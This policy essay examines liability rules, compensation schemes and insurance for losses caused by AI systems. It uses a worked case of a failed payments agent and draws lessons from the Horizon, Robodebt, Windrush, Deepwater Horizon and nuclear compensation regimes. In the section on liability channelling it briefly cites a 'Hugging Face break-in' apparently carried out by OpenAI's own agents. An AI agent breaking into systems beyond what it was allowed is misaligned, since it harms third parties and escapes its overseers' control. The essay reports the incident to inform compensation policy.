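Suppose victims lose $800 million, a court finds the developer 60% to blame and the payments firm 40%, and the payments firm is worth only $100 million. Under separate liability, each company owes only its own share. The developer pays $480 million, but the payments firm can pay only $100 million of the $320 million it owes, which leaves victims $220 million short. Under joint liability, victims can collect the whole sum from either company, so the developer must pay the $700 million that the payments firm cannot.

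The table also shows the results if the court refuses claims for purely financial loss, leaving only the $400 million for deaths and injuries.

| Rule | Developer pays | Payments firm pays | Losses left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate liability | $480 million | $100 million | $220 million |
| Joint liability | $700 million | $100 million | None |
| Separate liability, no purely financial loss | $240 million | $100 million | $460 million |
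| Joint liability, no purely financial loss | $300 million | $100 million | $400 million |

A rule against financial claims costs the victims more than separate liability does, yet it gets much less attention in the debate about AI. Victims might also recover less than the table shows, because in a bankruptcy the payments firm's banks and other creditors could take much of its $100 million first.

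Joint liability leaves the developer with a claim for $220 million against a bankrupt company. This is harsh, but fairer than leaving the loss with the victims, because the developer could have checked the firm's finances or insisted on insurance and a benefit claimant could do neither. The rule is much harder to defend when the developer's share of the blame is small. If that share were 5%, the developer would have to pay $700 million even though its own fault accounted for $40 million.

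Many American states have compromised. Texas generally imposes joint liability only on a defendant with more than half the blame. In the worked case, a developer with 51% would pay $700 million, while one with 50% would pay $400 million and leave victims $300 million short. The companies would spend heavily on lawyers to dispute that percentage point. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but usually only separately liable for pain and suffering.

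### Naming one party to pay first

Even under joint liability, victims may wait years for a court to find anyone liable. Liability channelling avoids much of that wait by legally directing all claims to one designated party, which may then recover money from others. The United States uses a form of it for nuclear accidents, under the Price-Anderson Act, and for oil spills.

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill. The act makes a "responsible party", usually the owner or operator of the ship or well, strictly liable for clean-up costs and certain losses.

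1. The Coast Guard or another federal agency identifies the source and notifies the responsible party, which has five days to deny the designation.
2. If it accepts, it must begin advertising within 15 days of the designation to tell people how to claim. If it refuses, the government advertises instead.
3. Claimants go to the responsible party first. It must have a procedure for paying interim claims, which cover part of a loss before the full amount is known.
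4. If it denies a claim or has not settled it within 90 days, the claimant may sue or apply to a public fund, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund.
5. The fund pays valid claims, up to a limit for each spill, and can then pursue the responsible party for the money.

The responsible party can escape liability if a stranger was solely to blame, but generally not by blaming its own contractor. The act also lets people claim for income lost because oil damaged natural resources they did not own. A fishing crew can therefore recover money that the ordinary rule on financial loss might deny them. The act does not cover deaths or injuries.

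The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 shows the advantage of paying claimants before a court divides the fault. BP, which held most of the lease, was paying claims within weeks. It was September 2014 before a judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to the rig's owner, Transocean, and 3% to the contractor Halliburton. By then BP had recovered $4 billion from Anadarko, one of its partners in the well. But BP was unusually able to pay, and it gave up the Oil Pollution Act's $75 million limit on damages, which a weaker company might have relied on.

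### Would channelling suit AI?

An oil spill usually has one obvious source, but several parties may shape what an AI agent does. The developer trains the model, the deployer sets its permissions, and a user or an outsider may give it the instruction that causes the harm. The designated party may therefore have had little control over the failure. Channelling is still workable because it determines only who pays first, and a court can divide the blame later.

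It matters more that victims and officials can identify the designated party quickly. In the worked case, the payments firm is obvious on the first day because the missing money passed through it, but the developer might take longer to identify. In the Hugging Face break-in, nobody could have named OpenAI until about a week after the intrusion ended. Investigators may never trace some agents that run on downloaded models.

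The ability to pay supports the opposite conclusion. If the law named only the payments firm, its $100 million would cover one-eighth of the losses. If the law named only the developer, the developer would have to pay $800 million first and could recover at most $100 million, leaving it to bear the same $700 million as under joint liability. A sensible rule would combine the two.

- When an AI system fails while providing a service to the public, the recovery lead names the deployer, and the developer must pay whatever the deployer cannot.
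- When a developer's own agents cause harm, as OpenAI's did, the recovery lead names the developer.
- When nobody can identify a responsible company within five days, a public fund accepts claims and looks for the company later.

A contract cap must not limit what the designated company can recover. Suppose the payments firm were rich enough to pay the whole $800 million, and its contract limited the developer's liability to $5 million. The developer would pay $5 million instead of the $480 million that matched its share of the blame, and would have much less reason to make its model safer. Developers would object that they set their prices assuming the caps would hold. They could raise their prices or require customers to have insurance, though either would make AI more expensive for small firms.

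The Oil Pollution Act's deadlines are also too slow for people who need money for rent. If the recovery lead named the payments firm on day 2, the firm could wait until day 17 to advertise. Claimants it had not paid might have to wait until day 107 to claim from the fund, and many of the evictions would have happened by then. A 14-day limit would be more useful for claims below $5,000. The average knock-on loss is $4,000, so most of the 100,000 people with such losses could use the faster route.

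## Compensating the people harmed

Once it is clear which company must pay first, somebody still has to decide how much each person should get. The worked case involves about 100,000 claims from people who lost a home, a car or a business, and another 200 for deaths and serious injuries. Courts would take years to decide that many claims, so governments and companies often set up a compensation scheme instead. The best evidence on how to design one for an AI failure comes from three scandals in which government bodies trusted faulty computer systems.

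### Three failures of computer systems

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Errors in the software sometimes made money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded the money from its subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, and prosecuted 700 of them and their colleagues. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" that could have caused the shortfalls.

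The Post Office opened a compensation scheme in May 2020, expecting a few hundred claims. By the November deadline it had received 2,417 and could not afford to pay them. It stopped processing claims until the government agreed to cover the cost, and made its first offers in March 2021. Separate schemes followed for people who had sued the Post Office and for people with criminal convictions. The table shows where the schemes stood in January 2026, according to *Government’s compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

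| Horizon scheme | Claims paid in full | Total paid, including interim payments | Share taking the fixed sum | Average working days to payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall (not convicted, did not sue) | 10,109 | £863 million | 73% took £75,000 | 95 fixed, 247 assessed |
| Group Litigation Order (492 people who sued) | 424 | £219 million | 37% took £75,000 | 24 fixed, 147 assessed |
| Overturned Convictions (courts cleared them) | 71 | £72 million | 87% took £600,000 | No data |
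| Convictions Redress (a 2024 law cleared them) | 463 | £295 million | 100% took £600,000 | 81 fixed, none yet assessed |

By the end of April 2026, more than 12,300 people had received about £1.56 billion in Post Office Horizon redress, according to the government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 30 April 2026* (2026). The government expects to pay £1.8 billion in total.

Missing records caused much of the delay. The scheme for people who had sued received only 51 full claims in its first ten months, because officials had underestimated how long the Post Office would take to supply figures on each person's losses. In the scheme for overturned convictions, officials and subpostmasters' representatives took a long time to agree how to value a loss. Claims arrived much faster after the government introduced fixed sums in 2023 and 2024 and the Post Office sent tens of thousands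 of letters. The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025) highlights a passage in the public inquiry's report saying that a "significant percentage" of the subpostmasters who had died since the inquiry began did so before receiving all they were owed.

Australia repaid the victims of Robodebt faster, once it had admitted the error. The scheme had used averaged incomes to bill people for supposed benefit overpayments. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people, and had paid most of it by the end of the year. The benefit agency already knew who had paid and how much, so most people did not need to apply.

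Compensation on top of the refunds took longer. A class action settled in November 2020 for A$112 million, or less than A$300 each for roughly 400,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission published evidence about what senior officials had known, and lawyers used it to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is the closest of the three to an AI failure. A self-learning model helped choose which families officials checked, and it used foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials stopped payments over small mistakes and demanded tens of thousands of euros back. In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, after a brief check of their case. At the time it expected about 26,000 victims. Roughly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of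 2023, and officials had accepted somewhat more than 40,000 by 2025.

Dutch parents who had lost more than €30,000 could ask for a full assessment, but many waited years for it. Officials had to rebuild each family's file from scattered records, and many parents objected to the results. When officials missed legal deadlines, courts imposed penalty payments, and those cases took staff away from deciding claims. Many families were also so deep in debt that the €30,000 would have gone straight to their creditors, so the government paused debt collection and paid off many of the debts itself.

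The refunds are the part of the Robodebt response most worth copying. A compensation scheme should automatically pay for losses that existing records can prove, and require applications only for losses that no agency has on file. In the worked case, nobody should have to apply for the missing $600, but someone who was evicted would need to apply, because the payments firm has no record of the eviction.

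### Who runs the scheme

The company that caused the harm has the records and the money, so it can usually start paying claims first. BP paid about $400 million in the months after the Deepwater Horizon spill, then handed the work to the new Gulf Coast Claims Facility, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg. The facility paid more than $6 billion to over 220,000 people and businesses in about 18 months, faster than any of the Post Office Horizon schemes. But BP was paying Feinberg's firm, and in February 2011 a judge ordered Feinberg to stop describing the facility as neutral or fully independent of BP.

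In 2012 an audit for the US Justice Department found that the facility had wrongly rejected or underpaid about 7,300 claimants, little more than 1% of the people and businesses that had applied. They received another $64 million, an average of nearly $8,800 each. This suggests that a scheme can be reasonably accurate even when the responsible company pays for it. But without the audit, the claimants who were owed money would probably never have learned of the errors.

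The Post Office ran the first compensation scheme for its subpostmasters, but few of them trusted it to value their losses. It had accused subpostmasters of theft for years, and a judge had just found its software faulty. The business department told MPs that letting the Post Office run the scheme had, in retrospect, been a mistake, according to the Committee of Public Accounts' *Government compensation schemes* (2026).

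Home Office officials disagreed, telling the same committee that on balance the body that caused the harm should provide the redress. The moral case for this is that giving the job to somebody else lets the department at fault forget about the harm. But the Home Office's own experience with the Windrush scheme, which it runs for people it wrongly treated as being in Britain illegally, suggests otherwise. In the scheme's first year, claims fell from about 200 a month to fewer than 50, partly because people feared that applying would bring immigration officers to their door.

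The original September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which Feinberg also ran, used public money, and the US attorney-general chose its administrator. In less than three years it paid about $7 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 injured people. About 97% of eligible families took part. The fund had advantages that an AI scheme might lack, including an unlimited budget and, for most of the dead, an employer or airline that could confirm where they had been.

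### A permanent body or a new one each time?

In most countries, officials design each compensation scheme from scratch. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2024) reviewed 19 British compensation schemes and other forms of redress, some of them more than 20 years old, and found officials repeating mistakes. The Home Office had found no clear precedent when it designed the Windrush scheme, even though British governments had already compensated coal miners, trawler crews and farmers. The National Audit Office recommended setting up a central team of experts by the end of 2024, and asked ministers to consider a permanent compensation body.

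The public inquiry into Horizon recommended such a body in July 2025. The government said it would respond by the summer of 2026, but it had not done so when the Committee of Public Accounts reported in September. The Cabinet Office told the committee that it was keeping an open mind but doubted that a single organisation could build schemes suited to very different victims. A second objection is that moving a scheme that is already running might delay payments. Ministers gave this reason for refusing when MPs asked the government in 2021 to move the Windrush scheme to an independent organisation.

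There is little evidence that permanent bodies decide claims faster. In 2022–23 Britain's permanent authority for victims of violent crime decided 41% of new applications within six months and 66% within a year. The Horizon Shortfall Scheme, which started from nothing, paid 46% of its settled claims within three months and 79% within a year. The comparison favours the Horizon scheme because its figures leave out people who were still waiting, and most of the settled claims were for a fixed sum. Victims of violence may also have to wait until doctors know how well they will recover.

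A permanent body can start work much sooner than a new one. According to the National Audit Office, setting up a new arm's-length public body in Britain takes 18 months on average, although officials can begin hiring and spending sooner. In the worked case, landlords would have evicted most of the affected tenants by the end of those 18 months.

Permanent bodies can also grow to meet demand. When British banks had to compensate customers for mis-sold payment protection insurance, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received 1.3 million complaints. It expanded from about 1,000 staff to about 4,000 and developed a tool in only six weeks to help them decide cases. It could do this partly because it can raise money from the industry, which a government department cannot do.

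The best arrangement is probably a small permanent office that keeps tested forms, software and a list of reserve assessors, and writes separate rules for each event. This would answer most of the Cabinet Office's objection, since victims of a payments failure and victims of infected blood need different tariffs but can use the same identity checks. American states could give this job to the offices that already compensate victims of crime. Those offices are small, but their staff know how to verify lost wages and send payments.

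### Who is eligible, and what must they prove?

A broad eligibility rule covers victims whom a narrow one would leave out, but it is slower to apply and lets in many people whom the scheme cannot help. By January 2026 the Windrush scheme had closed 9,224 claims, 56% of them with no award. The Home Office says that many of these applicants had suffered no financial loss or only harms that the scheme does not cover. The commissioner who speaks for Windrush victims believes that so many refusals undermine trust in the scheme, and plans to review a sample of them.

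Schemes also have to decide whether to compensate relatives. The Horizon inquiry recommended paying close family members who had suffered serious harm themselves. In the worked case, the simplest rule is to accept anyone on the list of missed payments and to treat a household evicted together as one claim. If a tenant's award already includes unpaid rent, the landlord should not have a separate claim for it, because that would make the scheme pay for the same loss twice.

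The standard of proof can affect how quickly a compensation scheme pays. At first, Windrush claimants had to prove some losses beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. In October 2020 the Home Office lowered the standard to the balance of probabilities, so claimants had to show only that a loss was more likely than not. Payments rose severalfold over the following year, though larger awards and more staff also helped. Eligible claims took about 14 months on average in 2020 and five months in 2025.

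The most generous standard is a reversed burden of proof, under which officials believe the claimant unless they find evidence against the claim. Britain's defence ministry uses it for veterans whom the armed forces dismissed or mistreated for being gay. This is fair when the government has destroyed the records, as it had in many of those cases.

Paying a fixed $3,000 for knock-on losses without asking for proof would be reckless in the worked case. About 1.9 million people waited for their money but suffered no knock-on loss. If 5% of them claimed anyway, the scheme would pay out $285 million by mistake, equal to more than two-thirds of the $400 million in real knock-on losses. Requiring one document, such as an eviction notice, a repossession letter or a bank statement showing the charge, would prevent most of these mistaken payments. Officials should collect whatever documents they can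 from courts and lenders, so that people who have just lost their home don't have to hunt for papers they left behind.

### Fixed sums or individual assessment

Individual assessment is meant to put people back where they would have been without the harm, and it suits losses that vary widely. However, it is slow and forces people to relive what happened. A fixed sum needs little evidence and treats everyone alike, but it pays some people too much and others too little. Many schemes use a tariff, which sets an amount for each type of harm. The Windrush scheme, for example, pays £500 to someone the health service turned away.

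The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, examined both individual assessment and fixed-sum offers. The Shortfall Scheme had settled 2,424 claims by individual assessment before the government offered everyone a fixed sum of £75,000. About 1,800 of those claimants then qualified for a top-up because they had settled for less. Williams thought it very likely that many people had undervalued their smaller claims, but he was also strongly inclined to think that many top-ups exceeded what people were owed.

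Williams also doubted that thousands of people who came forward after July 2024 had lost anything close to £75,000, because most would probably have claimed earlier if they had. He did not blame them for accepting the offer, but he feared that the growing bill would make officials less generous to subpostmasters with much larger losses, whose claims were already the hardest to settle. He hoped this fear was unfounded.

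People with large losses can lose most from accepting a fixed sum. Among those who had sued the Post Office, the average assessed award was about £724,000, nearly ten times the fixed £75,000. The people who chose assessment presumably had larger losses, so this doesn't mean that everyone who took £75,000 gave up a much larger award. Until the inquiry reported, the choice was irrevocable, and a claimant who chose assessment could end up with less than the fixed sum. The inquiry recommended letting people switch back to the fixed sum for three months after their first assessed offer. The Post Office had argued that this would encourage more people to ask for assessment and delay everyone's claims. The government accepted the recommendation for two of the schemes.

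### Interim payments

Some people cannot wait for a full decision, so many schemes make interim payments. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry's insurers opened a claims office nearby within days and advanced living expenses to families who had left on the governor's advice. They also reimbursed more than 600 people for lost wages. The law let the insurers make these payments without asking anyone to give up a legal claim. The insurers asked families to return whatever they did not spend, and some did. The emergency payments came to a little over $1 million, out of the roughly $71 million that the insurers eventually spent on claims and lawsuits.

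An interim payment can exceed the final award. The Windrush scheme avoids this by paying £10,000, the smallest award available, as soon as a person has shown some harm. The September 11th fund advanced $50,000 to bereaved families and $25,000 to people with serious injuries, and most final awards were far larger. A review of Britain's scheme for injured soldiers raised the concern that officials can use interim payments as an excuse to delay the full award.

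Horizon claimants who dispute an offer can receive much of it while the dispute continues. The scheme for those who sued pays at least 80% of the offer, and the Shortfall Scheme pays up to 100%. Every compensation scheme should adopt this rule. Without it, people who need money for rent have to accept low offers, and officials save money by delaying.

### Legal help and appeals

The Horizon schemes happen to allow a comparison of claimants with and without lawyers. The government pays £30,000 to a lawyer who helps a convicted client claim the £600,000 fixed sum. In the Shortfall Scheme, claimants get £1,200 worth of legal advice, and only after they receive an assessed offer. Only about 12% of people who answered an inquiry survey had taken legal advice while preparing their first claim. Williams called it "unconscionable and wholly unfair" that Shortfall claimants had to choose between a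 fixed sum and assessment without free advice. They still had no free advice on that choice in January 2026, although the government had opened a service to help people fill in forms.

A legal researcher told the Committee of Public Accounts that Windrush awards of about £11,000 could rise to about £80,000 when a lawyer was involved. Lawyers may take on the strongest cases, which would explain some of the gap. There are also reasonable arguments against involving lawyers. Sir Alan Bates, who led the subpostmasters' campaign, said their compensation schemes had "got bogged down in lawyers", and the Home Office did not fund lawyers for Windrush claimants because it hoped to make the scheme less confrontational.

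People with small claims should be offered advice rather than a lawyer each. In the worked case, if lawyers took a third of each $4,000 award, victims would lose a total of about $133 million. A $200 session with a trained adviser for the 30,000 people with the most complicated claims would cost $6 million. Lawyers should still represent the 200 families and injured people with claims worth millions.

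Claimants also need a way to challenge a bad offer. In the scheme for people who had sued the Post Office, 43% of those who settled did so after challenging their first offer. Most settled by negotiation, and only 27 of 425 cases needed an independent panel or reviewer. Claimants' groups said that some successful challenges in the Shortfall Scheme had produced ten times the original offer.

Under a newer appeals process for the Shortfall Scheme, a claimant who appeals can never end up with less than the best earlier offer. This removes the fear of losing money already offered, but it also gives everyone a reason to appeal. In the worked case, if 43% of 30,000 assessed claimants challenged their offers, the scheme would have 12,900 extra decisions to make, which would take another 32 working days at 400 decisions a day. This delay is tolerable, and accurate first offers would reduce it.

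### Giving up the right to sue

Companies usually want people who accept money to sign a release, a promise not to sue. Without one, a company might pay into a scheme and then face the same claims in court. Releases also make it easier to raise money, because the company knows what the event will cost. The September 11th fund required claimants to give up the right to sue the airlines as soon as they applied. Fewer than 100 families chose to sue. Their settlements averaged more than $5 million, compared with about $2 million for a death claim in the fund, though they may have lost relatives with unusually high earnings. Some families waited many years, and the last death case settled only in 2011.

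BP's facility also offered a quicker final payment of $5,000 to individuals and $25,000 to businesses that had already received an emergency payment. Claimants needed no further documents, but they had to give up any further claims. Well over 100,000 accepted. Some had probably lost little more than they were paid. Others may have signed because they needed the money and did not yet know how long their fishing or tourism business would suffer.

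The Post Office case shows how badly an early release can turn out. The 555 people who exposed the scandal in court settled in 2019 for £42.75 million, most of which went to the company that had financed their lawsuit. Because the settlement was "full and final", they could not use the compensation scheme that their victory had created. The government announced a separate scheme for them in March 2022, after a campaign, so they were among the last to receive proper compensation.

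In the worked case, an interim payment should never require people to give up any claims. A final payment could end claims for the losses it covers, such as rent arrears and moving costs, while leaving people free to sue over an illness that doctors have not yet diagnosed. Companies would get less certainty than they want, but most of the 100,000 small claims would be permanently settled.

### Deciding 100,000 claims

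Suppose the scheme has 100 assessors who each decide four claims a day. They would need 250 working days, or about a year, to decide all 100,000 claims. If 70% of claimants take a fixed $3,000, the assessors can decide the other 30,000 claims in 75 working days. The fixed payments still need a check of identity and one document. If a clerk can do 40 of these checks a day, 175 clerks could finish all 70,000 in 10 working days, which would meet the 14-day limit proposed earlier for small claims. Deciding the 30,000 assessed claims as quickly would take 750 assessors.

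Knock-on losses average $4,000 but vary from person to person, so the table uses an invented spread of losses with that average. It assumes that everyone who lost $8,500 asks for an assessment.

| Loss per person | People | Total loss | Scheme pays | Result for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 50,000 | $75 million | $150 million | Gains $1,500 |
| $3,500 | 20,000 | $70 million | $60 million | Loses $500 |
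| $8,500 | 30,000 | $255 million | $255 million | Paid in full, after waiting up to 75 days |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **$400 million** | **$465 million** | |

The fixed sum costs $65 million more than the real losses, but it lets the assessors finish 175 working days sooner. It leaves 20,000 people $500 short each, which is a fair bargain if they value quick payment. Raising the sum to $3,500 would cover their combined $10 million shortfall but cost $35 million, because everyone else who took the fixed sum would also get the extra $500.

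People who lost $8,500 but cannot wait 75 days may settle for the $3,000. If one in ten of those who lost $8,500 does so, perhaps to pay a rental deposit that week, 3,000 people will give up $5,500 each, or $16.5 million in all. They are likely to be the poorest of the group, with no savings and nobody to borrow from.

The scheme can avoid this by treating the $3,000 as a first instalment. Everyone with one valid document gets it, and anyone who lost more than $4,000 may then apply for the rest. The assessors still have 30,000 claims to decide and the total is still $465 million, but nobody has to choose between speed and full payment. The scheme would need 250 clerks instead of 175 to make the first payments in 10 working days. The $4,000 threshold excludes the 20,000 claims for a further $500, each of which would take an assessor as long as a large claim.

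Each of the 200 deaths and serious injuries needs its own assessment from the start, with an early payment for funerals and lost wages. A fixed sum would make little sense, because a family that has lost a parent and a patient who recovers within a year have very different needs.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

Repeated requests for documents are often the earliest sign of a problem with a compensation scheme. In a survey for the Committee of Public Accounts, 53% of respondents said the evidence demanded of them was unreasonable or too difficult to provide, and some complained that the body asking for it already had it. The 572 respondents heard of the survey through support groups and most had claimed over infected blood, so they do not represent all claimants. A scheme's staff can measure the problem by counting how often they write to each person for more documents. If many people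 receive a second request, the questions on the form are probably the wrong ones.

Official targets can hide long waits. In the scheme for people who had sued the Post Office, the government made 88.9% of first offers within 40 working days of judging the evidence complete, just short of its 90% target. But an assessed claim took an average of 521 working days, or about two years, from registration to final payment. A scheme should publish the full wait, starting from the day claimants first ask for help.

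Very uneven offers suggest that the amount depends on who assesses the claim, though some variation is proper because losses differ. To test whether the rules are too vague, a manager can give the same 100 claims to two assessors working independently. If one would pay a tenant $3,000 for an eviction and the other $9,000 for the same one, the scheme needs clearer rules before it makes more offers. Managers should also track the results of challenges. If most lead to a much larger award, the first offers are too low, and the scheme should reopen the claims of people who accepted theirs.

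## Arranging the money in advance

A claims office cannot pay anyone until somebody funds it. The Post Office's first scheme stopped work for this reason. In the worked case, lasting losses come to $800 million, and the fixed sums for small claims add $65 million. The payments firm is worth only $100 million. A company in that position would normally turn to its liability insurer, but in 2026 many American insurers asked permission to stop covering losses that involve AI.

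### Why AI is hard to insure

An insurer sets a price by estimating how often losses will happen and how large they will be. For AI, it has little evidence for either estimate. The chief executive of Marsh, an insurance broker, described claims so far as "very limited" in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). The known losses also vary enormously. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the C$812 that Air Canada owed a passenger with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

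A bigger problem is that many customers may suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each customer has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will nearly always fall between $70 million and $130 million. But if all 10,000 customers rely on one model that fails once in a century, the insurer pays nothing for 99 years and $10 billion in the year the model fails. The average is still $100 million a year, but few insurers would survive paying $10 billion at once.

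Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. According to Trout and colleagues, nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. But in another survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys may cover quite different companies, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

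The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about these problems would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", since existing policies already pay some AI claims. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that every new risk lacks a loss history. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers with very little data had estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. AI systems are also much cheaper to test than reactors.

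These are good answers to the complaint about missing data. They are less convincing about shared models, because even an insurer that knows the exact odds of a $10 billion loss needs $10 billion available to pay the claims.

### The insurers' retreat in 2026

Most business insurance policies written before the AI boom did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three forms of these exclusions.

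| Form | Cover it removes for harm arising out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work |

More than 60 insurance groups had filed to use AI exclusions by September. State regulators approved over 80% of large insurers' requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which relays a report by The Information. Insurers that have approval may not use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. In July, one of the people who wrote the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, and a lawyer told Jergler that some might not adopt them because broad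 exclusions make a policy harder to sell.

Some insurers wrote broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could therefore lose its cover because a complaint mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Marsh objects to broad exclusions because AI is becoming part of ordinary business, and insurers and customers will argue over whether it contributed to each loss.

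In the worked case, the ISO forms would affect only half the losses. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, reports that the forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. That definition easily includes the payment agents, so CG 40 47 would remove cover for the $400 million of deaths and injuries. But general liability policies rarely pay for purely financial loss, so the other $400 million would normally fall under the firm's professional liability policy. Berkley and some others have written exclusions for that type of policy too. ISO confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

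Some insurers instead sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re's policy pays when a model makes more errors than the insurer and the customer agreed to expect. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million for such policies, so a payments firm that wanted $100 million of cover would have to combine several, or keep an older policy that doesn't exclude AI. AI developers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have explored setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive is a sensible way to set money aside, but most of that money is still the parent's own.

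### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for a nuclear accident

American property and liability policies already exclude nuclear accidents, but this leaves a much smaller gap than the AI exclusions do, because a 1957 law, the Price-Anderson Act, provides other money. Under the Act, reactor owners are responsible for the public's claims even if a supplier was at fault, an arrangement called liability channelling. These are the amounts for 2025, from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

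1. Each plant site must have $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. A pool of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers provides it. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year on average.
2. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, whichever reactor failed. Each can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, which would raise $15 billion in total.
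3. If a court finds that even this may not be enough, the owners pay up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The maximum from all sources is then about $16.3 billion.
4. Congress decides whether to pay for anything above that. The act does not say where the money would come from.

The owners pay most of this money only after an accident. This saves them from keeping $15 billion idle, but it makes payment slow. An owner has to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. Once payments exceed 15% of the money available, a federal court must also approve a plan for who gets paid first.

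No accident has yet been large enough to draw on the shared layer. The most expensive so far, at Three Mile Island, cost far less than the private insurance cover at the time. Insurers paid evacuated families quickly, but that does not show whether the owners of 95 reactors would promptly pay for an accident at someone else's plant.

### Japan's fund for Fukushima

Japan had to find most of the money to compensate people for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident after it happened. Its law made the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), liable without limit but required only ¥120 billion of cover for the site, about $1.5 billion at the time. TEPCO has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over 80 times the required cover.

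In August 2011, five months after the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament passed a law creating a fund to keep TEPCO solvent and compensate the victims. The government issues bonds to the fund, which cashes them as needed and gives TEPCO the money to pay claimants. TEPCO and the other nuclear operators repay the government over several decades through yearly contributions. The other operators had not caused the accident, and could pass much of the cost on to their customers.

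Under the arrangement, TEPCO avoided bankruptcy and victims kept receiving money. But relying on the same approach for AI would be risky. Japan's power companies had regulated prices, customers who could not easily leave, and plants that nobody could move abroad. An AI developer may have none of these, and a government has much less power to make the developer's competitors contribute once they know the size of the bill.

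The American arrangement might not have been large enough either. The Congressional Research Service calculates that an accident involving three reactors at one American site would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, little more than half the $90 billion in damage that news reports attribute to Fukushima.

### Proposals for AI

Since the nineteenth century, shipowners have covered one another's liabilities through mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual for AI developers that would also enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. In January, Trout had suggested basing each developer's premium on its risk and level of activity. No single developer would control the board, so a mutual would be more independent than a captive insurer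 owned by one developer. But developers might refuse to join because they would have to show competitors their worst incidents. If they refused, Trout would have the government require cover for catastrophes and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint company.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who argued for strict liability, wants compulsory liability insurance. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the argument by comparison with cars. Nearly every American state requires drivers to have liability insurance, so insurers pay for crashes and have good reason to fund honest safety tests. However, requiring AI developers to buy insurance would not ensure that insurers offer it. OpenAI's reported $300 million in coverage would pay for less than 40% of the losses in the worked case.

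Investors could supply some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes. Investors pay in advance, earn interest, and lose their money if a defined disaster happens. The cash is then available even if the developer is bankrupt. But the bond needs a trigger that nobody can dispute, such as an earthquake's magnitude, and finding the cause of an AI failure may take a year.

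The government could also insure developers itself. In a 2024 paper, Trout proposed a compulsory programme in which developers would pay fees for a government promise to cover losses that no private insurer could bear. Since there is no loss history, officials would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers' own, with a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. Developers that reduced their estimated risk would pay less. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) combines compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal cover for the rarest and largest losses.

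CSIS recommends four measures. The government would build a database of AI incidents. State insurance commissioners would agree on how broad exclusions should be and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI. Licensed private bodies would verify AI systems against safety standards. Congress would prepare a backstop, which is a government promise to pay losses above what insurers and companies can cover, but would activate it only once there was enough data to design it well.

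Only the backstop would directly provide money for victims, and one version of the verification measure could reduce what they receive. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a company with a verified AI system is not liable for the harms the verification covers. Victims could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier. If the payments firm's system had been verified, proof of careless testing alone might not be enough for its victims to win.

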